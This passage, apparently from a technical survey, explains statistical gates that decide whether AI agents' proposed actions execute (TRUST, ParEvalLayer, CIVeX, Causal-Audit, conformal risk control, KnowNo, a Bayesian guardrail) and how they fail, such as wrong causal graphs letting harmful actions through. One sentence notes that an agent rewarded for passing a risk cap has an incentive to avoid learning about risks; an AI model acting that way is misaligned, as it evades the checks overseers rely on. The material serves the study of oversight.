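The greedy rule did almost as well as TRUST in the end and better in two of the six combinations. Nearly half of the changes it accepted were useless or harmful, but it accepted over three times as many of the improvements as TRUST did. It was less stable, with its largest fall in performance during a run averaging 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. That matters if people use the agent while it is changing.

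TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than these results. At the settings used, it ensures only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. It also relies on an assumed limit on the bias from reusing test questions. The 10-point tolerance makes changes easier to accept and may explain why TRUST found more improvements than PACE. ZayxShawn had tried a different form of online false discovery control without this tolerance, and that method missed the planted improvement at a strict setting.

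### Deciding before an evaluation is complete

Teams that compare two agents often want an answer before an expensive benchmark run is complete. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) presents a gate that uses the results so far to promote the new agent, reject it, continue testing or abstain. The gate first checks that the completed tasks cover every part of the benchmark. It then repeatedly draws random samples from the observed results, a method known as the bootstrap. It promotes or rejects only if at most 5% of these samples show the opposite result. If the evidence is still unclear when the budget runs out, it abstains.

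Huang and Shen replayed completed evaluations as if each had stopped early. They considered a share of the tasks sufficient if the gate promoted at most 5% of the agents that were not better, rejected at most 5% of those that were, and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided. The tasks also had to cover the required parts of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
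| AppWorld | Using apps | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 20% |
| tau-bench | Helping users in conversation | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repairing software | Not reached at 95% |

The gate's usual problem was leaving comparisons undecided rather than deciding them wrongly. After a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it met the error targets but left 94% of comparisons undecided. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still undecided after 95% of the tasks. The figure for tau-bench is less certain because it comes from only six pairs of agents.

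Some of this indecision comes from the bootstrap, which treats the completed tasks as a sample from an endless supply. Once an agent has done 95% of a benchmark, the remaining 5% can hardly change its final score, and the bootstrap overstates the uncertainty about that score more than fourfold. The larger estimate is more appropriate if the team wants to know which agent will do better on new tasks.

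The order of the tasks matters too. On tau-bench, Huang and Shen ran the cheapest quarter of the tasks first and then forced a decision. This cost 11.5% as much as a full run but left out required parts of the benchmark. The shortened evaluation wrongly rejected the tested agent in four of the five comparisons where that agent was better by more than 5 points.

ParEvalLayer's 5% check applies to a single look, taken at a budget fixed in advance. A team that checks a live evaluation after every task would need a sequential boundary, such as a confidence sequence. The replays did not test such a boundary.

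## Actions whose effect the data cannot show

Confidence bounds and e-values account for random error. They do not help when the data are misleading in the same direction every time, which can easily happen when an agent learns from records of what people did.

Suppose an agent proposes restarting a slow service and checks how earlier restarts went. It has records of 100 hours that followed a restart and 100 hours that did not. Engineers usually restarted the service at quiet times. The table shows the average number of failed requests per hour.

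| | After a restart | Without a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 20 (90 hours) | 10 (10 hours) |
| Busy hours | 130 (10 hours) | 100 (90 hours) |
| All hours | 31 | 91 |

A restart adds 10 failures an hour in quiet hours and 30 in busy ones. Overall, it appears to prevent 60 failures an hour, but only because most restarts happened when there was little traffic. Traffic is a confounder, a cause that influences both whether someone takes the action and the outcome.

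If the records include traffic, the agent can adjust for it. It compares quiet hours with quiet hours and busy hours with busy hours, then averages the two differences according to how common each kind of hour is. Half the hours here are quiet, so a restart adds (10 + 30)/2 = 20 failures on average. If x stands for the level of traffic, the general formula is

effect = Σ_x P(x) × [average outcome with the action at x − average outcome without it at x].

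### When more data will not help

A causal effect is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would reveal it exactly. Grigoryan (2026), in *Identification*, lists three conditions under which the adjustment formula gives the right answer:

- Unconfoundedness: once the observed causes are held fixed, no other cause influences both the action and the outcome.
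- Positivity: every kind of situation includes some cases with the action and some without it. If the engineers had never restarted the service in busy hours, the records could not show what a restart does then.
- Consistency: the recorded action is the same as the proposed one and affects only its own case. A restart that pushes traffic onto a neighbouring server breaks this condition.

A lower confidence bound deals only with estimation, which means approximating the effect from a limited sample. Identification is a separate problem. Suppose nobody recorded the traffic, and restarts appear to prevent 60 failures, with a standard error of 5. The 95% lower bound is then about 52. With 100 times as many records, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the bound rises to 59, but a restart still causes 20 extra failures. More data of the same kind only moves the gate's lower bound closer to the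 wrong estimate of 60.

An analyst who assumes nothing about the hidden cause can still calculate a range for the effect, though a wide one. In *Partial Identification*, Mendez (2026) simulates 1,000 workers, some of whom took a training course. Of those who took it, 63.6% found jobs, compared with 25.4% of the others. The difference is 38 percentage points, but the true effect of the course was 27, because experienced workers were more likely both to take the course and to find work. Without a record of experience, the analyst could conclude only that the effect was between −30 and +70 points.

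The data never show how the trained workers would have done without the course, or how the others would have done with it. When the outcome is yes or no, the range of possible average effects, calculated without assumptions about these missing results, is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. A gate that executes only when the whole range is above zero would therefore never act on such records. To act, it would need either an assumption about the causes or an experiment.

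### How CIVeX decides

CIVeX, the four-verdict gate from Rovai's May 2026 preprint, takes its assumptions from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A double-headed arrow between the action and the outcome marks a hidden common cause. The operator commits to the graph in advance, and CIVeX neither learns it from data nor checks it.

For each proposed action, Rovai describes four steps:

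1. CIVeX executes calls that only read or compute something, and rejects malformed or forbidden ones.
2. For any other call, it searches the graph for a way to identify the effect. This is usually a set of observed causes to adjust for.
3. If it finds one, it estimates the effect and a 95% lower confidence bound. It executes the action if the bound is at least zero and the action's cost is within a limit. Otherwise, it rejects the action.
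4. If it finds none, it calls for an experiment, provided the action is reversible and its cost is within the limit. Otherwise, it abstains. After an experiment, it decides again using the new data.

Rovai's example is a proposal to add an index to a database table. In the graph, query volume and write volume affect both the decision to add an index and the time saved, and there is no hidden cause. After adjusting for both volumes, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The cost is 0.05, below the limit of 0.5, so CIVeX executes the action. If the graph also had a double-headed arrow, which marks a hidden cause, CIVeX would call for an experiment or abstain, even with the same records.

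The gap between 3.10 and 2.85 reflects only random error. Suppose engineers tended to add indexes just before hardware upgrades, and the upgrades alone saved 4 milliseconds. The index would then slow queries by 0.9 milliseconds, but the lower bound would still be 2.85.

CIVeX issues a certificate with each execution that records the graph, the assumptions, the estimate, the bound and a fingerprint of the data, so an auditor can check the decision later. The certificate also lists the largest potential harm, but in the example this is just the action's cost of 0.05. The cost limit therefore does not cap the damage if the estimate is wrong.

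### The benchmark

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated proposals of six kinds, including database indexes, service restarts and changes to caches. About half were harmful. Each proposal came with past records, a graph and matching data from a simulated randomised trial.

In the 1,050 cases that Rovai calls moderate confounding, any hidden confounder was weak. In the other 840, which Rovai calls adversarial confounding, the hidden confounder was strong enough to make harmful actions look useful and useful ones look harmful. The table gives false executions as a share of all proposals, and average utility per proposal.

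| | Moderate: false executions | Moderate: utility | Adversarial: false executions | Adversarial: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing gate | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| PolicyGate | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
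| Refuse everything | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Execute every valid call | 50.3% | −0.64 | 45.5% | −0.03 |

PolicyGate is a simple rule that relies on the apparent effect in the records. Under moderate confounding it made no mistakes, while CIVeX executed only 60% of the useful actions. Under adversarial confounding, PolicyGate did worse than refusing everything.

Rovai also varied the strength of the hidden confounder. PolicyGate had higher utility than the other gate up to a strength of 1.5 (2.65 against 2.24) and lower utility from 2.0 upwards (1.92 against 2.24), a range that includes the 2.5 used for the adversarial cases in the table. Which gate is better in practice therefore depends on how strong hidden confounding is in real work, which a simulation cannot determine.

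The two Claude models received the graph, a summary of the data, two worked examples and an instruction to execute only if the lower bound was not negative. Opus did as well as CIVeX under moderate confounding but abstained too often under adversarial confounding. According to the abstract, CIVeX is the only method, apart from the all-knowing gate, that beats refusing everything without any false executions. By Rovai's figures, Opus also did this in the adversarial cases, although its results cover only five of the seven batches because the budget ran out.

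### The experiments do most of the work

When Rovai replaced every call for an experiment with an abstention, utility under moderate confounding fell from 2.29 to 2.04, still well above the 1.43 from refusing everything. The graph and the lower bound were therefore useful even without experiments. Under adversarial confounding, utility fell to 0.99, the same as refusing everything in that setting, so the entire gain over refusing everything came from the experiments.

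This is because the graphs in the adversarial cases contain a double-headed arrow, so CIVeX never acts on the records. It runs a trial if one is available and abstains if not. That is also why its utility stayed at 2.24 at every strength of confounding. A gate that followed the same rule without a graph would have made practically the same decisions, but the comparison does not include one.

The trials are unrealistically good. Each one provides 500 unbiased results, carries a penalty of 0.05 units and harms nobody, even when the action being tested is harmful. A useful action gains 2 to 3 units on average, so with such a small penalty almost any trial is worth running. Real experiments on live systems can do damage.

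CIVeX also runs trials only when the graph leaves the effect unidentified. If the graph identifies the effect but the estimate is imprecise, CIVeX rejects the action. It would therefore reject the earlier server change, with its lower bound of −0.29, even if a trial were easy to run and likely to show whether the change helps. It would make more sense to reject an action only when the upper bound is below zero, and to consider a trial when the interval includes zero.

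### What zero false executions show

CIVeX had no false executions in 1,890 cases, but the benchmark made them unlikely. In the adversarial cases, harmful actions caused an average loss of 2.5 to 3.5 units, and useful ones an average gain of 2 to 3 units, depending on the kind of work. A trial with 500 results estimates these effects with a standard error of about 0.24. Even the smallest average is more than eight standard errors from zero, so the estimate hardly ever has the wrong sign. Slightly harmful actions would be a harder test, but the benchmark contains almost none.

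Rovai also calculates how high the true failure rate could be. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,890 independent cases, that is 0.16%. But the cases came in seven batches, each generated from its own random seed, and for seven batches the limit is 43% (the exact limit is 35%, because the rule is rough for such a small number). Rovai recommends the batch-based figure for generalising beyond the benchmark, though neither figure covers situations the simulation leaves out.

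The benchmark's credit for refusing harmful actions also helps cautious gates. Without it, CIVeX would reach about 61% of the all-knowing gate's utility under adversarial confounding, not 81%. Rovai tried 20 combinations of other weights but kept this credit in all of them.

One of Rovai's further tests used data on infants in a US health programme, with simulated outcomes. Executing everything would have been a mistake in 6.5% of 7,470 cases, and CIVeX reduced this to 0.13%, with or without experiments. This result is better evidence for the lower-bound step, although the graph was correct and included every confounder.

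The test on real logs is much weaker. It used 48 products from the online shop ZOZOTOWN and counted a recommendation as useful if the product's click rate was above average. CIVeX made no false executions and got 56.2% of the products right. The published percentages imply that 27 of the 48 products, also 56.2%, were below average. With no false executions, CIVeX must have refused all 27. Those account for every product it got right, so it seems to have refused the other 21 as well.

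### When the graph is wrong

The guarantee for CIVeX assumes a correct graph. In the original paper, Rovai tested this assumption by replacing observed confounders with a double-headed arrow. There were still no false executions, but the share of proposals that were useful and went ahead fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. A graph that omits a hidden cause altogether is more dangerous than the one in this test, which still showed that something was missing.

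Rovai (2026), in *Who Verifies the Graph?*, tested that case in September. Deleting the double-headed arrow left every certificate valid under its own assumptions, but raised false executions from zero to 15.3% of all proposals at the benchmark's usual strength of confounding. Of the actions CIVeX executed, 91% were harmful, and 97.1% of the useful actions never went ahead. Utility fell from 2.27 to 0.35, below the 0.98 for refusing everything.

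When the hidden cause had a strength of 1.0 or less, the wrong graph did better than the correct one, scoring 2.79 against 2.27. This was because CIVeX could act on the records without waiting for a trial, and the hidden cause was too weak to change any decision. An operator who saw only such results would have no reason to suspect that the graph was wrong.

Reversing a single arrow can do even more damage. Suppose a cache adds 0.8 milliseconds of overhead to each request but saves 3.3 milliseconds by reducing the number of database calls, for a net saving of 2.5 milliseconds. If the graph wrongly shows the number of calls as a cause of the decision to add the cache, rather than a result of it, CIVeX adjusts for it and compares systems with the same number of calls. That removes the saving from the comparison, so the cache seems to slow each request by 0.8 milliseconds. In simulated cases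 with these effects, and harmful ones built the same way, the reversed arrow led to false executions in 48.9% of proposals, and no useful action went ahead.

Another mistake made the gate too cautious instead. When Rovai's graph treated a variable caused by both the action and the outcome as a confounder, useful executions fell from 52.9% to 7.9% of proposals, and there were no false executions.

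As a safeguard, Rovai ran a randomised trial before each execution that relied on past records. If the confidence intervals from the trial and the records did not overlap, CIVeX treated the graph as wrong. This caught every harmful execution caused by the missing or reversed arrow and raised two false alarms in 555 executions with a correct graph.

After such a warning, the gate can refuse the action or decide again from the trial data. At a confounding strength of 1.0, the check flagged 547 of 554 executions, all of them useful, because it detected a bias too small to change the decision. Refusing them lost 98.7% of the useful actions, while deciding again kept utility at 2.76. With the reversed arrow, deciding again worked only if CIVeX ignored the graph and compared the trial's two groups directly.

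Checking executions also doesn't recover the useful actions that CIVeX rejects because its graph is wrong. At the benchmark's usual strength, eliminating the false executions took 127 trials per 1,050 proposals. Recovering the useful actions took another 614, because Rovai had to check the rejections too. The total of 741 is exactly the number CIVeX uses with the correct graph. In these cases, leaving the hidden cause out of the graph reduced the number of trials only because CIVeX skipped trials it needed.

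Sensitivity analysis is a less demanding precaution. It calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reverse the decision. Rovai expects it to reduce the damage when a causal model omits a cause, but not when the model has cause and effect backwards.

These results still need independent confirmation. Rovai is the sole author of both papers, and no one else appears to have replicated the results. Reviewers for the NeurIPS workshop *Who Verifies the Agents?* did challenge some claims in the second paper. In response, Rovai added a full account of the trials and corrected a statement that rejections carry no certificate.

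### Checking the data before learning a graph

Operators can also use algorithms to infer a graph from data, such as measurements of a server's performance over time. These algorithms make their own assumptions and can return a false graph without warning. *Causal-Audit* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks the data first and abstains if the assumptions look badly violated.

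Causal-Audit produces four risk scores, each of which estimates the probability that the algorithm will fail. Failure means a false positive rate above 50% or missing more than 80% of the true links. The scores cover changes in the system's behaviour over time, irregular or missing measurements, successive measurements too similar to add much information, and possible signs of hidden causes.

The theory behind the decision is the same break-even calculation as in the server example. If a correct graph is worth u, a failure costs v and abstaining costs w, the operator should run the algorithm when

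probability of failure < (u + w) / (u + v).

With u = 1, v = 9 and w = 0.5, the limit is 15%. In practice, Ruiz and colleagues set the limits from simulated data so that the algorithms fail on fewer than 20% of the datasets recommended for them. This failure rate is an average, and an individual dataset can be much riskier. For PCMCI+, one of the two algorithms covered, the limit on the highest of the four scores is 0.70.

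Ruiz and colleagues tested Causal-Audit on about 500 simulated datasets. Running PCMCI+ on all of them gave a false positive rate of 38%. With Causal-Audit's default settings, the rate fell to 14%, but only 68% of the datasets received a recommendation. A stricter setting lowered the false positive rate to 9% and the share of datasets with a recommendation to 51%. Of the 160 datasets on which Causal-Audit abstained, 133 would have led to a false positive rate above 50%. It also made recommendations for 33 of the 150 datasets with severe violations.

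These figures may be optimistic because the researchers explored the full collection of datasets while designing the system. On 21 datasets from other sources, they report that every decision was consistent with the known properties of the data. But seven of the 15 datasets that received a recommendation had at least one risk score of 1.00, and the published rules require the system to abstain when any score exceeds 0.90. The researchers attribute the high scores in three of these cases to variables that nearly duplicate each other, but the rules contain no exception for such variables.

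Causal-Audit is least informative about hidden causes. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that observed data cannot reveal these directly, so the system looks for indirect signs, such as relationships that change over time. Eighteen of the outside datasets form nine pairs, and the two datasets in each pair differ mainly in whether they contain a hidden cause. Causal-Audit made the same decision for both datasets in every pair, and it recommended going ahead with six of the nine that contained a hidden cause. A randomised trial would be a more direct check, but an operator cannot safely run one on an irreversible action.

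## Limits on the probability of harm

An operator who cannot safely run a trial may want to rule out dangerous actions, however large the possible gain. A risk limit does this by capping the probability or expected size of harm. A penalty for harm does not, because a large enough gain can always outweigh it. Suppose a server change has a 6% chance of losing 20 units and otherwise gains 10,000. Its expected value is about 9,399 units, so a gate that maximises expected utility executes it. A gate that caps the probability of harm at 5% refuses it, and would do so even if the gain were a million units.

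A limit on the probability of harm can be worth having because the people who would suffer the harm may not share in the gain, and the estimate of the gain may come from someone who wants the action to go ahead. But a limit adds little when the losses already make the gate strict. Derner added one to CATWAY, the robot gate, by capping the probability that an instruction is unsafe. The mean loss on household instructions barely changed, from 0.277 to 0.278, because the loss of 20 for an unsafe execution already meant that the gate approved only instructions that were almost certain to be safe.

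### Which quantity to cap

A limit can apply to the probability of harm, to the expected loss or to the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Financial risk managers call the last measure conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. The table shows all three measures for four server changes, ignoring gains.

| Change | Probability of harm | Expected loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
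|---|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of losing 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 16 |
| 1% chance of losing 500 | 1% | 5 | 100 |
| 30% chance of losing 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 1 |
| 60% chance of losing 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 2 |

In the first row, four of the worst five cases in a hundred lose 20 units each and the fifth loses nothing, so their average loss is 80/5 = 16 units.

Suppose the limits are 5% for the probability of harm, 1 unit for the expected loss and 10 units for the worst cases. The first change fails only the limit on the worst cases, and the third fails only the limit on probability. The second passes only the limit on probability, which doesn't depend on the size of the harm. The fourth passes only the limit on the worst cases, because its losses are frequent but small.

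A cap on expected loss can also permit an action that risks disaster, if the disaster is rare enough. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 900,000 units has an expected loss of 0.9, which is within the limit, but the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is 18.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

All of these limits need an estimate of the risk. Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, keeps expected loss below a limit without requiring the gate's probabilities to be calibrated. It uses past cases for which the right answer is known and which played no part in building the model. It then proceeds as follows:

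1. The operator defines a loss for each case, with a largest possible value B, and a setting that makes the gate more or less cautious. A more cautious setting must never increase the loss in any case.
2. For each setting, the procedure adds up the losses the gate would have incurred on the n held-out cases.
3. It chooses the least cautious setting for which (total loss + B) / (n + 1) is at most the limit.
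4. The gate uses that setting on the next case.

The extra B accounts for the worst possible outcome in the next case. If no setting qualifies, the gate uses its most cautious one.

Suppose engineers have reviewed 199 past proposals, and the gate executes any proposal whose risk score falls below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the gate executes a harmful proposal and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. With a limit of 5%, the number of harmful executions plus 1 can be at most 5% of 200, or 10. The procedure therefore picks the most permissive threshold that would have let through no more than nine harmful proposals. Like the guarantee for CIVeX, this one limits how often a proposal is both harmful and executed.

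The method needs many more cases when harm is rare and large. If a faulty execution loses 90 units and the limit on expected loss is 1 unit, 199 cases allow only one faulty execution. With fewer than 89 cases, the B term alone exceeds the limit, so the gate must refuse everything. Capping the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 cases with no harmful executions.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds on average over both the past cases and the new one, so the expected loss may exceed the limit for an operator's particular set of past cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the model could miss. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage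 points. Results above 10% must therefore have been common, though some of that spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images. The average is close to the limit because the method is only slightly more cautious than the limit requires. *ReCIRC* (2026) restates the result that, under mild conditions, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the limit, which is 1 percentage point in the server example.

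The requirement that caution never adds to the loss excludes some important cases. On a server with an unrepaired fault, refusing a sound repair also does damage, so a stricter gate prevents some losses and causes others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, however low the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) sets out one of their remedies, which assigns each case the worst loss it would incur at the chosen setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but if the loss from refusing everything already exceeds the limit, no setting qualifies.

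*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach, proving that the guarantee holds whenever the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one case barely changes the loss. Losses that fall as caution increases are one way to get this stability, and other procedures may have it too.

These limits on the probability of harm also depend on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could just as well have appeared anywhere among the old ones. This assumption fails if the agent gets a new model, if users start asking for different things, or if the gate's decisions change which proposals arrive.

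### A robot that asks when it has more than one option

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early use of these ideas for language-model robots. KnowNo builds on conformal prediction, the special case in which the loss is 1 if a set omits the right answer and 0 if the set includes it.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each option, and KnowNo keeps those whose probability reaches a cutoff. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the person the remaining options and asks.

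If the cutoff were 20% and the model assigned 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, the robot would ask. If the probabilities were 90% and 5%, the robot would go ahead.

Ren and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option in each of 400 labelled examples. They then set the cutoff so that few correct options fall below it. Because the set of examples could be an unlucky one, they added a margin that makes the guarantee hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn. For a target of 85% correct plans, this margin means calibrating at about 89%, so that at most 43 of the 400 correct options fall below the cutoff.

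In tasks with several steps, the robot's actions affect what it sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same kind of calibration and also fine-tunes the language model.

The table shows results from two tests with real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. In the other, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen.

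| | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for plans, but the robot often asked for help, at least once in 92% of food-sorting trials. With a simpler method, which adds options until the model's own probabilities reach a chosen total, the robot had to ask in 81% of kitchen tasks to get the same share of plans right as KnowNo. With a worse model, KnowNo's guarantee still holds, but the robot asks more. When KnowNo used GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, 87% of plans in the kitchen scenarios were still correct, but the robot asked for help in 86% of the scenarios.

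Only 76% of the kitchen tasks succeeded, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the person answers correctly. The guarantee limits how often mistakes happen, whether or not they cause harm. If 15% of plans may be wrong, putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as fetching the wrong drink. An operator who wants to limit harm would have to give those two mistakes different losses, as conformal risk control allows.

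### When the new cases differ from the old ones

Later work has examined what happens when exchangeability fails. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound for a filter that learns from people's feedback which robot states to treat as suspect. If the filter may miss a share ε of the error states under the original conditions, then with plenty of data the limit under new conditions becomes

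ε + 2d − d²,

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any set of error states. With ε and d both at 5%, the limit rises to almost 15%. A change that leaves the pattern of errors alone does no damage, however. A robot that starts farther from an obstacle may still make its errors in the same places.

If the operator knows how the mix of cases has changed, the procedure can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applied this to multiple-choice questions from different subjects, using the similarity between prompts to set the weights. The resulting prediction sets contained the right answer more reliably than the standard method's. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation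 Shifts* (2025) found that the standard method was still roughly at its target on average when the mix of subjects changed. But its results varied more between mixes than a corrected method's, which matters because an operator usually faces only one mix.

Derner compared CATWAY with a conformal set rule modelled on KnowNo. With the two new robots, the rule's average loss was close to CATWAY's, but its worst result across the six model configurations was a loss of 0.210 per instruction, compared with 0.138 for CATWAY. The rule's guarantee no longer applied with these robots, and Derner did not measure how often the set contained the right answer.

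### How a limit can make free information harmful

In 1974, Roger Blau pointed out that free information can make a planner worse off if the planner sets a limit on the probability of a bad outcome.

Suppose an action gains 10 units if it goes well and loses 20 if it goes badly, and the gate refuses any action with a risk above 5%. At a risk of 4%, the gate executes the action, which is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 8.8 units. Now suppose a free test is available that lowers the risk to 1% half the time and raises it to 7% the other half. At 1%, the action is worth 9.7 units. At 7%, it is still worth 7.9, but the gate refuses it and gains nothing. The expected value with the test is therefore 9.7/2 = 4.85 units, which is less than the 8.8 units expected without it.

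*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) proves when more information can increase expected loss. It studies experiments whose results someone else will act on, or whose results bind the experimenter to a fixed rule, such as a legal duty to respond to a safety inspection in a certain way. When the unknown has finitely many possible values and the rule depends only on the posterior, more information never increases expected loss if and only if the expected loss under the rule is a concave function of that posterior. Roughly, the average of the losses at two posteriors must never exceed the loss at their average. A cap breaks this condition because the value of the action drops suddenly from 8.5 units to 0 at a risk of 5%. A cap at 33.3%, the risk at which this action breaks even, would satisfy the condition because the value would already be 0 there.

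Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced this kind of limit into mathematical planning, replied to Blau in 1975, and the argument continued into the late 1980s. Which side is right depends largely on what the limit is for.

One answer is to apply the cap to the whole plan instead of to each result. A plan to run the test and then execute whatever the result has an overall risk of 4%, so it is allowed and is still worth 8.8 units. The test adds no value here, but it no longer reduces the plan's value. But the gate would sometimes execute an action after a test result that puts its risk at 7%, which may be what the operator wanted to prevent.

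Alternatively, the cap may stand for a loss that the calculation left out. If the operator considers a 5% risk the break-even point for a gain of 10, the implied loss is 190, not 20. With that loss, executing at a 4% risk is worth only 2 units. The test raises this to 4 because it lets the gate avoid the 7% cases. Using the larger loss therefore makes information useful again and removes the need for a separate limit.

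A defender of the cap can also accept the result. If the 7% cases involve particular people, the cap protects them from a risk that is hidden in the average, at a loss of 3.95 units. But an operator who defends the cap this way cannot consistently skip the test, because those people face the same danger whether or not anybody measures it. An agent rewarded for getting actions past a cap has an incentive to avoid learning about risks, so the operator should decide which tests are compulsory.

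### Satellites and poor tracking

When tracking data show that a satellite will pass close to another object, its operator computes the probability of a collision and moves the satellite if that probability exceeds a threshold. NASA's usual threshold for uncrewed satellites is 1 in 10,000. SpaceX has reported a threshold of about 3 in 10 million for its Starlink satellites.

A large fleet needs a lower threshold because the risks add up. If 100,000 passes each had a collision probability just under NASA's threshold, the expected number of collisions would be about ten. If each probability were just under the Starlink threshold, the expected number would be 0.03.

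In these cases doing nothing is the dangerous option, and the computed probability can make it look safe. Suppose two objects collide if their centres pass within r metres of each other. Tracking puts the distance at d metres, with a typical error of s metres in each direction. If r is small compared with s, the usual calculation gives approximately

collision probability = (r² / 2s²) × exp(−d² / 2s²).

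The table uses a collision distance of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 200 metres. Only the tracking error changes.

| Tracking error | Collision probability, per million | Manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000? | Manoeuvre at 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 | No | Yes |
| 100 m | 680 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 m | 185 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 km | 49 | No | Yes |
| 20 km | 0.12 | No | No |

When the tracking uncertainty is 50 metres, the probability of collision is low because the tracking is good enough to show that the objects will probably miss. At 1 kilometre, it is low because the objects could be anywhere in a large area, only a tiny part of which would mean a collision. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) describes this effect, called probability dilution, and warns that an analyst who takes the low figure at face value may conclude that an endangered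 satellite is safe.

If the tracking error in this example exceeds about 707 metres, the computed probability stays below NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 even when the estimated miss distance is zero, so two satellites on a collision course would not trigger a manoeuvre. The same happens with the Starlink threshold when the error exceeds about 13 kilometres.

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson made this the central example of *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017; journal version 2019). False confidence means that a method often assigns a high probability to a false statement. With a tracking error of 1 kilometre, the usual calculation always gives at least a 99.995% probability that the satellites will miss, even when they are about to collide. The paper proposes using confidence regions instead, so that an operator treats a pass as safe only if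 the region rules out a collision. With the same error, a 95% region extends about 2.4 kilometres from the estimated position, and the operator would manoeuvre.

Defenders of the computed probability answer that it matches the collision rate over many passes. If objects are equally likely to pass at any point in the surrounding area, a million passes with an estimated miss distance of 200 metres and an error of 1 kilometre will result in about 49 collisions. An operator who manoeuvred every time would make about 20,000 manoeuvres for each collision avoided. With an error of 20 kilometres, an operator using the 95% region would have to manoeuvre whenever the estimated miss distance was below about 49 kilometres.

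In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Tore Schweder argued instead that the problem comes from calculating the probability from a distribution over positions, and that a confidence distribution for the distance itself avoids it. In the 1-kilometre example, their method gives about 98% confidence that the distance is 10 metres or less. This figure shows that the data cannot rule out a collision, but reading it as the probability of a collision would be a serious mistake.

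Balch, Martin and Ferson want a high chance of an alarm when a collision is coming, whereas the usual calculation gives the chance of a collision in view of the data. Setting a threshold on the chance of a collision does not ensure a high chance of an alarm when one is coming. A practical compromise is to compute the highest collision probability across possible sizes of tracking error. For an estimated miss of 200 metres, the maximum is about 920 in a million, which occurs at an error of 141 metres. Since this is above NASA's threshold, the operator should seek better tracking before dismissing the pass.

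### Blocking an action when a plausible theory predicts harm

The collision calculation uses a known model of how satellites move, but an agent in a less familiar setting may have several competing theories of what its actions do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action against the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

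Suppose three theories fit the data so far.

| | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 70% | 0.1% |
| Theory B | 25% | 2% |
| Theory C | 5% | 40% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 2.6%, so a gate with a 5% cap would allow the action, even though the probability of harm is 40% if theory C is true.

The proposed guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a chosen share of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail blocks the action if any plausible theory gives a probability of harm above the cap. With a share of 10%, theory C is excluded, the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is 2%, and the guardrail allows the action. With a share of 4%, theory C is included and the guardrail blocks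 the action.

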